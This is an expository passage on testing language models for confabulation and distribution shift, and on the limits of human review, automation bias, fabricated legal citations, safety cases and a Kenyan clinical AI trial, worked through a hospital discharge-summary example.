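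Removing information from a longer conversation is harder to do well. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. One message broke off at "I'd like", and Grok 4.3 interpreted the user's cholesterol results without having received the question. Language models from other companies graded the responses, and the share they marked as overconfident ranged from 8% for Opus 4.8 to about 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

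Those rates are rough. Afrasyab audited 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable and that 7 asked for editing or administrative help, where expressing doubt would be odd. The four models that graded the responses were also lenient. On a sample of 50, they accepted 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%.

Image models can fail even when it is obvious that information is missing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a blank image, no image or an unrelated photograph instead of a mammogram. When asked to rate how suspicious the breast image looked, InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the above" in 75% to 100% of cases. Lingshu chose that option only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma never chose it for that photograph.

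The hospital's own template is the most likely source of false premises. If every summary has a heading for complications after surgery, the model may fill it in for patients who had no operation. The hospital could run 100 records from patients who had no operation and count how many drafts describe a complication. It could also run 100 records from patients who did have complications after surgery, to check that the model still reports them.

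### Automated search for failures

Testers can use a program to search for inputs that cause failures. The program starts from an ordinary input, makes many slightly different versions, runs the model on each, and keeps those that come closest to causing a failure to use in the next round. This type of search found gpt-oss-20b's trouble with two sevenths.

Such a search needs a grader that can check thousands of outputs with little effort. For the hospital, a program could delete, repeat or reorder parts of a record and flag any draft that mentions a drug missing from the altered version. The search might reveal, for example, that the model invents a painkiller whenever the medication list is empty and the notes mention pain.

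A search for failures will also find the grader's mistakes. If the record lists paracetamol and the draft uses the American name, acetaminophen, a simple grading program will flag the drug as invented. The search then produces more records with paracetamol, because it keeps whatever the grader flags. Someone has to read the flagged drafts before counting them as failures. The count is also not a failure rate unless the testers correct for how the search selected the records, as in importance sampling.

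### Error detectors under changed inputs

Changed inputs can affect error detectors as well as the model itself. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested this with programming problems. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote solutions and then judged each one correct or incorrect. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted whether each judgement was right. The team knew which judgements were right because they had run each solution against a set of tests.

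The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct judgement above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The problems came in Python, C++ and Java versions, and no problem used in training appeared in the test. The average AUROC was 0.76 when the probe was trained and tested on the same programming language, and 0.67 when the languages differed.

The size of the drop depended on which language the probe was trained on. A probe trained on C++ fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on Python, while one trained on Java scored 0.74 on both Java and C++. The model's own confidence in its judgement stayed at 0.64 on average when the language changed, so it was stable but not very informative. A probe restricted to the part of the model's internal activity that controls its judgement lost less, falling from 0.76 to 0.73, but a second model, gpt-oss-20b, did not show the same advantage.

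The probe's score fell further when the type of problem changed. It scored 0.70 on the algorithm puzzles it was trained on but 0.48, no better than chance, on practical tasks that use software libraries. A similar probe that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better. It scored 0.66 on the practical tasks, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on them.

This was partly because the probes had mostly learned to recognise hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, the first probe's AUROC after a change of language was about 0.62. A similar detector at the hospital might learn that long surgical records are risky without learning to tell a bad draft of such a record from a good one. The hospital should therefore include the detector in every out-of-distribution test it runs on the model.

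### From the changes tested to the next one

One failure proves that a system can fail in that way but doesn't show how often it will. The 69.1% confabulation rate from the audit of Apple's model applies to questions like the 110 in the test. The share of a user's questions that have a false premise of this kind has to come from the operational profile. If that share is 1 in 100, those questions alone would cause about 7 confabulations per 1,000 questions, compared with about 7 per 100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

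If a hospital tests its software on 300 random records from a neighbouring hospital and finds no serious confabulations, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below about 1%. The result doesn't extend to a third hospital, or to the neighbouring one after it buys a new record system.

Passing many different tests does not by itself support a wider claim, because testers choose changes that they can think of and carry out, and nobody can say what those changes are a sample of. If software passed tests of 20 kinds of change, and these were a random sample of the changes it will meet, the rule for clean tests would apply to changes instead of records. At 95% confidence, no more than 14% of future changes would then cause a failure.

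The experiments also give little reason to expect that a model that handles one change well will handle another. The 2026 models that coped well with shuffled options still chose wrong answers when the right one was missing. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5's score for extracting information fell by 2% when the cases contained irrelevant detail and by 39% when they contained emotional language, while Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 40% with emotional language. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks with removed or altered inputs, and found that newer models scored higher but could be as brittle as older ones or more so.

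A varied set of tests is still better than a narrow one because it can rule out particular weaknesses, such as a preference for option A. The hospital can also get closer to a random sample by listing its last ten real changes, such as a new ward, a new form or a merger with a clinic, and testing the software on records from after each one. Ten passes would give a weak bound, but one that applies to changes that really happen. The chance that the next change causes a failure would be below about 26% at 95% confidence, provided that future changes resemble past ones.

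### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Since no set of tests covers every change, some systems also check each new input for signs that it is unfamiliar. A typical detector converts every record into a list of numbers, so that similar records get similar lists. It then measures how far a new record is from the nearest ones in the reference set and flags the record if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as one that only 1% of ordinary records exceed. The hospital can use its own test records as the reference set, so it doesn't need to know the model's training data.

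Ordinary code can detect a blank image or an empty medication list more reliably than a model like MedGemma. Afrasyab likewise recommends detecting missing information separately instead of relying on the model's output to reveal it.

The earlier example with unusual patients shows what a detector could add. The software wrote 518 bad summaries a year, 500 of them for the 10,000 unusual patients. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the unusual patients and 5% of the routine ones, and that within each group the flags are independent of the errors. It would flag 12,500 records, and their summaries would include about 401 of the 518 bad ones. The other 117 would be among the 87,500 unflagged summaries.

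This works only because the errors are concentrated among unusual patients. This kind of detector measures whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the output is wrong, so it will flag a harmless new letterhead and miss an invented drug in the summary of a typical record. Afrasyab considers the hardest and most realistic case of missing information to be a fluent, complete-looking question that lacks one key fact. For example, a record that never mentions whether the patient smokes looks almost the same as one that does.

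The detector's performance may not carry over either. The hospital could measure the 80% only on kinds of unusual patient it already knew about, and a new kind might look more like routine patients.

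## Human review of generated text

The hospital's last safeguard is the doctor who reads each draft and signs it. With the patient mix in the earlier example, the software writes 518 seriously wrong summaries a year. Doctors who catch 70% of them let 155 through, and doctors who catch 40% let 311 through.

### Four steps that can fail

To remove an invented statement, a reviewer has to notice that it needs checking, find evidence that didn't come from the model, compare the two and correct the text. The error remains if any step fails. Suppose doctors notice 80% of the invented statements, find the relevant part of the record for 95% of those, compare correctly 95% of the time and correct the text properly 97% of the time. They remove 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 of the errors, or about 70%. Most of the remaining errors are ones they didn't notice.

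An invented prescription is hard to notice because it reads just like a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong output. It adds that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Bad summaries are probably even harder to notice because they are rare. At a rate of 518 in 100,000, a doctor who signs ten summaries a day sees a bad one about every 19 working days. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and a doctor who has read 190 sound drafts in a row has little reason to suspect the next one.

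At 20 minutes per draft, checking every draft fully against the record would take about 33,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 20 full-time doctors. The hospital bought the software to save time, so its doctors will check only some statements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to verify.

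A reviewer can also miss an error while looking at the right page of the record. If the record shows that a doctor stopped warfarin on Tuesday but the draft lists it as a current drug, a reviewer who only searches the record for "warfarin" will find the word and accept the claim. A correction can be incomplete too, as when a reviewer deletes an invented blood thinner from a summary but leaves in the instruction for the family doctor to arrange weekly blood tests for it.

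### Trials in which doctors received wrong advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Researchers can measure its effects by planting errors in a model's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

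Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% without planted errors and 76.1% with them.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the result doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice made a right decision much more likely and wrong advice lowered accuracy below its baseline.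 This suggests that wrong advice does cause some of the mistakes.

Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were categories, not prose, so fluent writing can't explain the effect.

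### When assistance helps

Average accuracy can improve even while automation bias does harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

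Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at average accuracy.

The citations strongly affected whether the physician kept a right answer. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to.

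Relying on the sources was still reasonable overall, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. The comparison of 23 with 25 decisions is also small, and the researchers didn't assign the convincing citations at random, so questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Even so, these physicians had explicit instructions to judge the sources separately from the answer, and most busy doctors will do less checking than that.

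Other trials give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, summarises three of them:

- In 2024, Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning when physicians had access to GPT-4.
- In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer.
- In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. They did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

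Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of other specialists, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the assessments wholesale. But the two groups' notes could look alike on average even if a few doctors had accepted a dangerous mistake.

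None of these experiments measures the hospital's detection rate. They mostly tested diagnosis and treatment decisions, in which a doctor has to judge whether advice is sound. A reviewer of discharge summaries can look up most statements in the record, which should make checking easier. But Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of their recommendations, whereas the hospital's doctors would see about one bad draft in 193.

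### Fake cases in court filings

Lawyers keep filing citations to court cases that language models invented, even though these should be among the easiest confabulations to catch, because a lawyer can look up the case. Court records are therefore useful evidence of how review fails in ordinary work.

One of the most detailed accounts is a February 2026 ruling by New York federal judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark dispute. Affable's lawyer had filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He said he found cases through online searches, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research service vLex, the citation checker Paxton AI and one more AI check. He did not check the citations himself, and said he had no time to visit the law library, where he could have used a full legal database.

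The lawyer suggested that the automated checks had introduced the false citations. Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that he had generated them with AI and failed to verify them. Either way, the brief contained 14 invented cases after three AI reviews. A lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of the faulty citations two days after he filed the brief.

With the judge already watching his citations, he cited another nonexistent case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.", in a reply brief. He defended it with a screenshot of a search whose third result had a similar name, but that case had a different reference number and concerned credit reports, not the New York consumer law he was discussing. The first result was the case he had meant to cite, so he had the evidence on his screen and still failed to compare it properly.

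Failla struck the filings and entered judgment against his client. According to National Law Review (2026), in October she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the false citations.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them reads the cited cases. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois court sanctioned a law firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 in December 2025. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the partner used ChatGPT for part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider reading the cited cases part of his final review. He maintained that only one of 58 citations was false. The other side then identified 14 instances where cited cases didn't support the brief's claims. The court criticized the lawyers most harshly for not disclosing the full extent of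 the errors once they had had time to discover it.

Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find such mistakes, but they miss them too. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an appeal decided in March 2026, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases that he said came from someone else's brief. Mondaq reports that the judges were also troubled that the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed. The invented cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, which may be why nobody looked them up. Reviewers could miss an error in a discharge summary for the same reason if it falsely lists a common drug for a common disease.

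The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that, in a Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. In Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that went with them. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, the court ruled that this did not correct the filing.

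Judges' offices can also miss fabrications in generated text. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi court order that a law clerk drafted with AI. The order quoted invented legislation and cited statements from people who didn't exist. An appeals court moved the case to another judge in October 2026.

### Why the number of cases is not a rate

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database held about 1,600 cases from 35 countries by June 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

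The American entries that involve lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in 2026 by early October. The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI or what share of the false citations courts noticed. The 2026 count would mean that about 0.04% of the briefs were faulty if lawyers filed a million of them and courts noticed every fake, but 3.6% if lawyers filed 100,000 and courts noticed one fake in ten.

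The counts also depend on which cases they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 in England and Wales for 2026. However, the Bureau searched only published judgments and included other problems with AI, such as machine-written witness statements.

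Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. In a Canadian database described in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), the number of decisions rose from 104 in all of 2025 to 146 between January and September 2026. A fall could mean that lawyers check more carefully, or that judges have stopped writing about every fake they find. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). Central reporting would improve the count of sanctions but leave out the fakes that nobody notices.

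### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that adding a human reviewer can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that allow or regulate government algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. He cites evidence that people often follow wrong recommendations and override right ones. If so, requiring oversight provides little protection, but it still makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame for its errors from those who built or bought it to the reviewer.

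The hospital could easily make this mistake. If asked about the 518 bad summaries, its managers might answer that a doctor signs every one. Unless someone has measured how many errors the doctors catch, the number of bad summaries reaching patients could be 155, 311, or nearly all 518. The doctors would also be responsible for errors they had no time to find.

Defenders of human review reply that it works when people design it well and measure it. Some evidence supports them. The dermatology physicians corrected almost five times as many answers as they spoiled, and the lawyer who checked the *Flycatcher* brief quickly found its fake cases. Human authors also make mistakes, so a reviewed draft only has to be safer than the summary a doctor would otherwise have written.

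This reply doesn't really contradict Green, who wants agencies to show evidence that proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about who must provide the evidence and when. Green's position seems stronger, since a hospital can measure its reviewers on test drafts without exposing any patient to those drafts.

### Linking claims to their sources

The most obvious improvement is to show the source of each statement next to it, which saves the reviewer a search. But the results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The hospital should probably display the exact words from the record, so that the doctor compares two short passages instead of just seeing that a link exists. Links won't reveal an omitted allergy, because the draft contains no statement about it to link.

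Source checks catch more errors when the reviewer reads the source instead of only confirming that it exists. An analysis by LawDistrict, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classified 3,609 errors in American cases. Invented cases accounted for 53%, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Looking up each case would expose the invented ones, and searching the ruling for the quoted words would expose the false quotations. Ordinary software could do both, but catching a misdescribed case is harder because someone has to read and understand the ruling.

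Text generated with retrieval still needs human review. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyer Ex Machina reports that Shay Elbaum has proposed that anyone who cites an unpublished case attach a copy. This would at least require lawyers to find the case before citing it.

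### Planted errors and second readers

The hospital can test its doctors with planted errors, just as it can test its graders. Suppose it plants 200 a year and the doctors catch 140. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 76%. If the doctors catch the model's own inventions equally often, between about 125 and 190 of the 518 bad summaries get through. Software must hold back every altered draft until someone has removed the planted error. Planting would also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers more alert.

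A second reader can catch some errors the first one misses. The benefit is smaller if both readers miss the same errors or if each reads less carefully than they would alone.

| Review | Bad summaries missed, out of 518 |
|---|---|
| One reader who catches 70% | 155 |
| Two readers who each catch 70%, with independent misses | 47 |
| Two readers who each catch 70%, but half the errors are subtle | 79 |
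| Two readers who each catch 40%, with independent misses | 186 |

In the third row, each reader catches 95% of the obvious errors and 45% of the subtle ones, so most of the errors the first reader misses are also hard for the second to catch. The last row shows a situation like the one at the Illinois law firm. If two readers are less careful because each relies on the other, they can miss more errors than one careful reader would.

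If two readers check the same text without seeing each other's findings, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 28, and 21 are on both lists. The second reader found 70% of the first reader's errors. If that reader's 28 are also 70% of all the errors, there are 40 in total. The two readers found 37 different errors, so about three remain.

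This calculation assumes that the readers' misses are independent, and it can be far too optimistic when they aren't. For the subtle errors in the third row, it would give an estimate of about 20 missed bad summaries, when the readers actually missed 79. Planted errors avoid this problem if enough of them are subtle.

### AI that checks AI

Checking a recommendation with other models is much cheaper than asking a second doctor. Qazi and colleagues tested one way to do this in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. The treatment group also received two cues. One stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks. The other showed an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for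 each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The effect could be large or barely noticeable, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general warning. But the trial is direct evidence that AI checks can improve human review. The physicians still made the decision, whereas the lawyer in *Flycatcher* used AI checks instead of reading the cases.

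If a traffic light at the hospital turned red for 80% of bad drafts and 5% of sound ones, about 5,400 drafts a year would get a red light. Only one in 13 of those would be bad, so doctors might learn to ignore the warning. The other 104 bad drafts would get a green light, which could make doctors check them less carefully. The checking models may also make the same mistakes as the first model.

The system could instead hide doubtful outputs, so that nobody sees a bad suggestion. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this helped overall but increased false negatives, meaning problems that people fail to identify. Charlotin is testing an AI tool that looks for fake citations, but told AFP that he can't guarantee it won't make mistakes.

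### Random audits of approved texts

Planting errors in summaries tests how well reviewers catch them. To measure how many errors remain after review, the hospital could have a separate clinician fully compare a random sample of 1,000 approved summaries a year with their records. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 333 hours, 1% of the time needed to check all 100,000 this way.

A simple random sample would be too small to measure rare errors well. If 155 bad summaries remain after review, the hospital would find an average of 1.6 in its annual audit, and none in 21% of years. With a 70% detection rate, however, about 150 of the bad summaries would belong to the 10,000 unusual patients. If the hospital takes half of its audit sample from this group, it can expect to find seven or eight bad summaries, and it can still estimate the total by weighting the results.

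The auditors shouldn't know who approved a summary or whether that doctor had doubts about it. They will miss some errors too, so the hospital should plant a few errors in the audited texts as well.

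## Combining the safeguards in high-stakes use

The hospital now has a test, an error detector and doctors who read the drafts. It still has to decide whether to use the software, for which patients and under what conditions.

### Setting limits before testing

The hospital first has to define a harmful error. Its original test counted only serious inventions. Mukundan and colleagues describe other ways a fluent summary can change the clinical meaning of a record, such as turning a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy" or leaving out an investigation whose result is still pending. Omissions like the second need their own definition and limit.

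The hospital should also choose its limits before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be under pressure to accept whatever rate the software achieves. Suppose it decides that at most 100 summaries containing a serious invented statement may reach family doctors each year.

The easiest way to meet this limit is probably to restrict the inputs. In the earlier example, the software writes 518 bad summaries a year, 500 of them for the 10,000 unusual patients. If doctors wrote those patients' summaries, the software would draft the other 90,000 and get 18 wrong before any review. In practice, a rule such as "no patients with records from another hospital" would miss some unusual patients. If it missed one in five, the software would write 118 bad summaries.

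But unusual patients have long records, so theirs may be the summaries doctors most want to hand over. Suppose the hospital therefore lets the software draft every patient's summary. It tests the software on a random sample of discharges to estimate the failure rate, and on deliberately altered records to find particular weaknesses. It then uses labelled drafts to set the threshold at which the detector withholds a draft. Doctors write the withheld summaries from scratch, and they review and sign the rest.

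### Why catch rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the detector withholds 60% of the bad drafts, which leaves 207 of the 518. In tests, doctors catch 70% of bad drafts. If they also catch 70% of these, then 62 bad summaries will reach family doctors, well within the limit. If the errors that pass the detector are also harder for people to spot, and doctors catch only 40% of them, then 124 will get through and the hospital will exceed its limit.

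The lower figure is consistent with the tests, because the 70% is an average over all bad drafts and doctors may have done much better on those that the detector withholds. In every row of the table, doctors would catch 70% of the 518 bad drafts if they saw them all.

| Doctors' catch rate on the 311 the detector withholds | Doctors' catch rate on the 207 it passes | Bad summaries that get through |
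|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 62 |
| 90% | 40% | 124 |
| 100% | 25% | 155 |

The two separate catch rates therefore show only that the number will be between 0 and 155. Multiplying them gives the right answer if the detector and the doctors fail independently. In the last row, the detector prevents no errors because the doctors would have caught everything it withholds.

The safeguards are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose the model lists aspirin for a heart patient whose record never mentions it. Many heart patients take aspirin, so the model may add it to every draft, and a detector that looks for disagreement between drafts will find none. The doctor may also accept the aspirin because it is common.

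A detector can also affect how carefully doctors read. If it withholds 5% of the sound drafts along with the bad ones it catches, doctors will see one bad draft in about 460, instead of one in 193. They may then find it harder to stay alert, especially if they know that software has already checked the text. The hospital therefore has to measure how often doctors catch the bad drafts that pass the detector, under real working conditions.

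### Silent running and staged release

The hospital can collect such drafts by running the software silently for a few weeks. The software drafts a summary for every patient on the day of discharge, but doctors still write their own, and nobody sends out the software's drafts. This puts no patient at risk, and it tests the software on records as they stand that day. Graders can also compare the software's summary with the doctor's for the same patient.

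Suppose graders read 1,000 silent drafts, half of them for unusual patients. They would find about 25 bad ones, and the detector would pass about 10 of those. If doctors then caught four of the 10 in a test, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 12% to 74%, which includes both 40% and 70%. To estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital would need about 100 bad drafts that the detector had passed. To find them, graders would have to read about 5,000 drafts for unusual patients, which would take roughly 1,700 hours.

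A hospital that can't afford this should plan on the lower catch rate. It would then expect 124 bad summaries, so it would have to withhold more drafts, pay for more thorough review or exclude unusual patients after all.

If the expected number is acceptable, the hospital can release the software on a few wards with a stopping rule written down beforehand. For example, a separate clinician might check the first 1,000 approved summaries in full, and the hospital would stop the release if three or more contained a serious invention. If 1 in 1,000 approved summaries is bad, which is exactly the limit, this rule will stop the release about 8% of the time. If 5 in 1,000 are bad, it will stop the release about 88% of the time. Once every ward uses the software, random audits replace the full check.

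The hospital should retest the software after any change to the model, the prompt or the record system. It should also retest when the users change, because a new group of junior doctors may catch fewer errors. Old test records are useful for checking that known faults haven't returned, but the hospital needs new ones to estimate the new failure rate. Its contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running until the retest is complete.

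### Safety cases

The hospital still has to explain why all this evidence justifies using the software. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence to a bounded claim about safety in a stated use. The hospital's might look like this:

- Claim: over the next year, at most 100 summaries of adult patients will reach family doctors with a serious invented statement.
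- Argument: the software makes few such errors, the detector withholds some of them, and doctors correct enough of the rest.
- Evidence: the random test, the silent run, and the doctors' results on bad drafts that passed the detector.
- Assumptions: next year's patients resemble those in the tests, the graders missed very little, doctors read as carefully in ordinary work as they did in the test, and nobody changes the software.

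Writing the argument down makes it easier to criticize. A critic can accept every test result and still reject the claim, for instance because the doctors knew they were being tested.

Doubt about the assumptions also raises the expected number of bad summaries. Suppose the hospital expects 100 if all the assumptions hold, and is 90% sure that they do. If one fails, it thinks all 518 bad summaries could get through. The expected number is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 518, or about 142, which is over the limit. If the hospital had no idea how many bad summaries a failure could let through, it would have to allow for all 100,000 summaries being wrong, and the expected number would exceed 10,000. That is far too pessimistic for software that has passed a test, but it shows why a safety case needs evidence about what happens when an assumption fails.

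Small doubts also add up. If an argument has five assumptions and each is 98% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 90%.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, called a Validity Case, for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. An institution would have to state each claim it relies on, give the evidence and explain where the claim stops applying. It would also have to specify what it would do if the justification failed, such as narrowing the permitted use, withdrawing the claim or reviewing decisions already made. For the hospital, a review would mean rechecking summaries it has already sent, which is much easier if it has kept every draft and a record of which software version produced each one.

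### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone through several of these steps with a tool called AI Consult. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first put decision trees into its electronic records, but fixed rules couldn't handle the variety of cases its clinicians saw. It then added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician asked. A later version reads the notes during each visit and comments without being asked.

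The best evidence on confabulation comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026), a review of live records. Physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%), mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or wrong drug names. Harmful recommendations were more common, with 115 cases. Of these, 67 appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out at most 48 (42%). That is close to the pessimistic figure in the hospital example, although these clinicians were treating patients, not proofreading a draft.

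The tool also helped in 118 cases, where the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been in the clinician's first version.

OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, and Penda then studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Nicholas Okumu reports in Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026) that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These process measures are useful but don't show whether patients recovered better.

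Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial included 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The team randomly gave 52 of them access to AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

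| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but less than 9% of those in the comparison group. Records were clearly better with the tool, and reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

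Independent reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to AI Consult. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with up to about 64 such events per 100,000 patients. The trial's abstract concludes that the assistance "was safe", but the discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

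The trial's main results don't include a count of confabulations. Red alerts appear when the model flags something in the notes as wrong or harmful. A panel rated 1,000 outputs linked to these alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe. But advice can be unsafe without containing an invention, and the panel rated only outputs with a red alert.

After red alerts, the officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. The panel rated all but 82 of the 1,000 outputs at least "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were responses to advice with that rating. In the trial, officers often failed to make full use of good advice, whereas in 2024, harmful advice often ended up in the notes. The hospital's doctors could make both mistakes, by accepting an invented drug in one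 draft and deleting a real allergy from another.

The trial tested the model together with these officers and their clinics, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a hospital that drafts discharge summaries. Penda already had regular audits and peer review, which may have left less room for improvement. The trial also illustrates the problem of retesting, because OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results were published in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate.

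### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 9, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Neither article sets a specific level of accuracy or risk.

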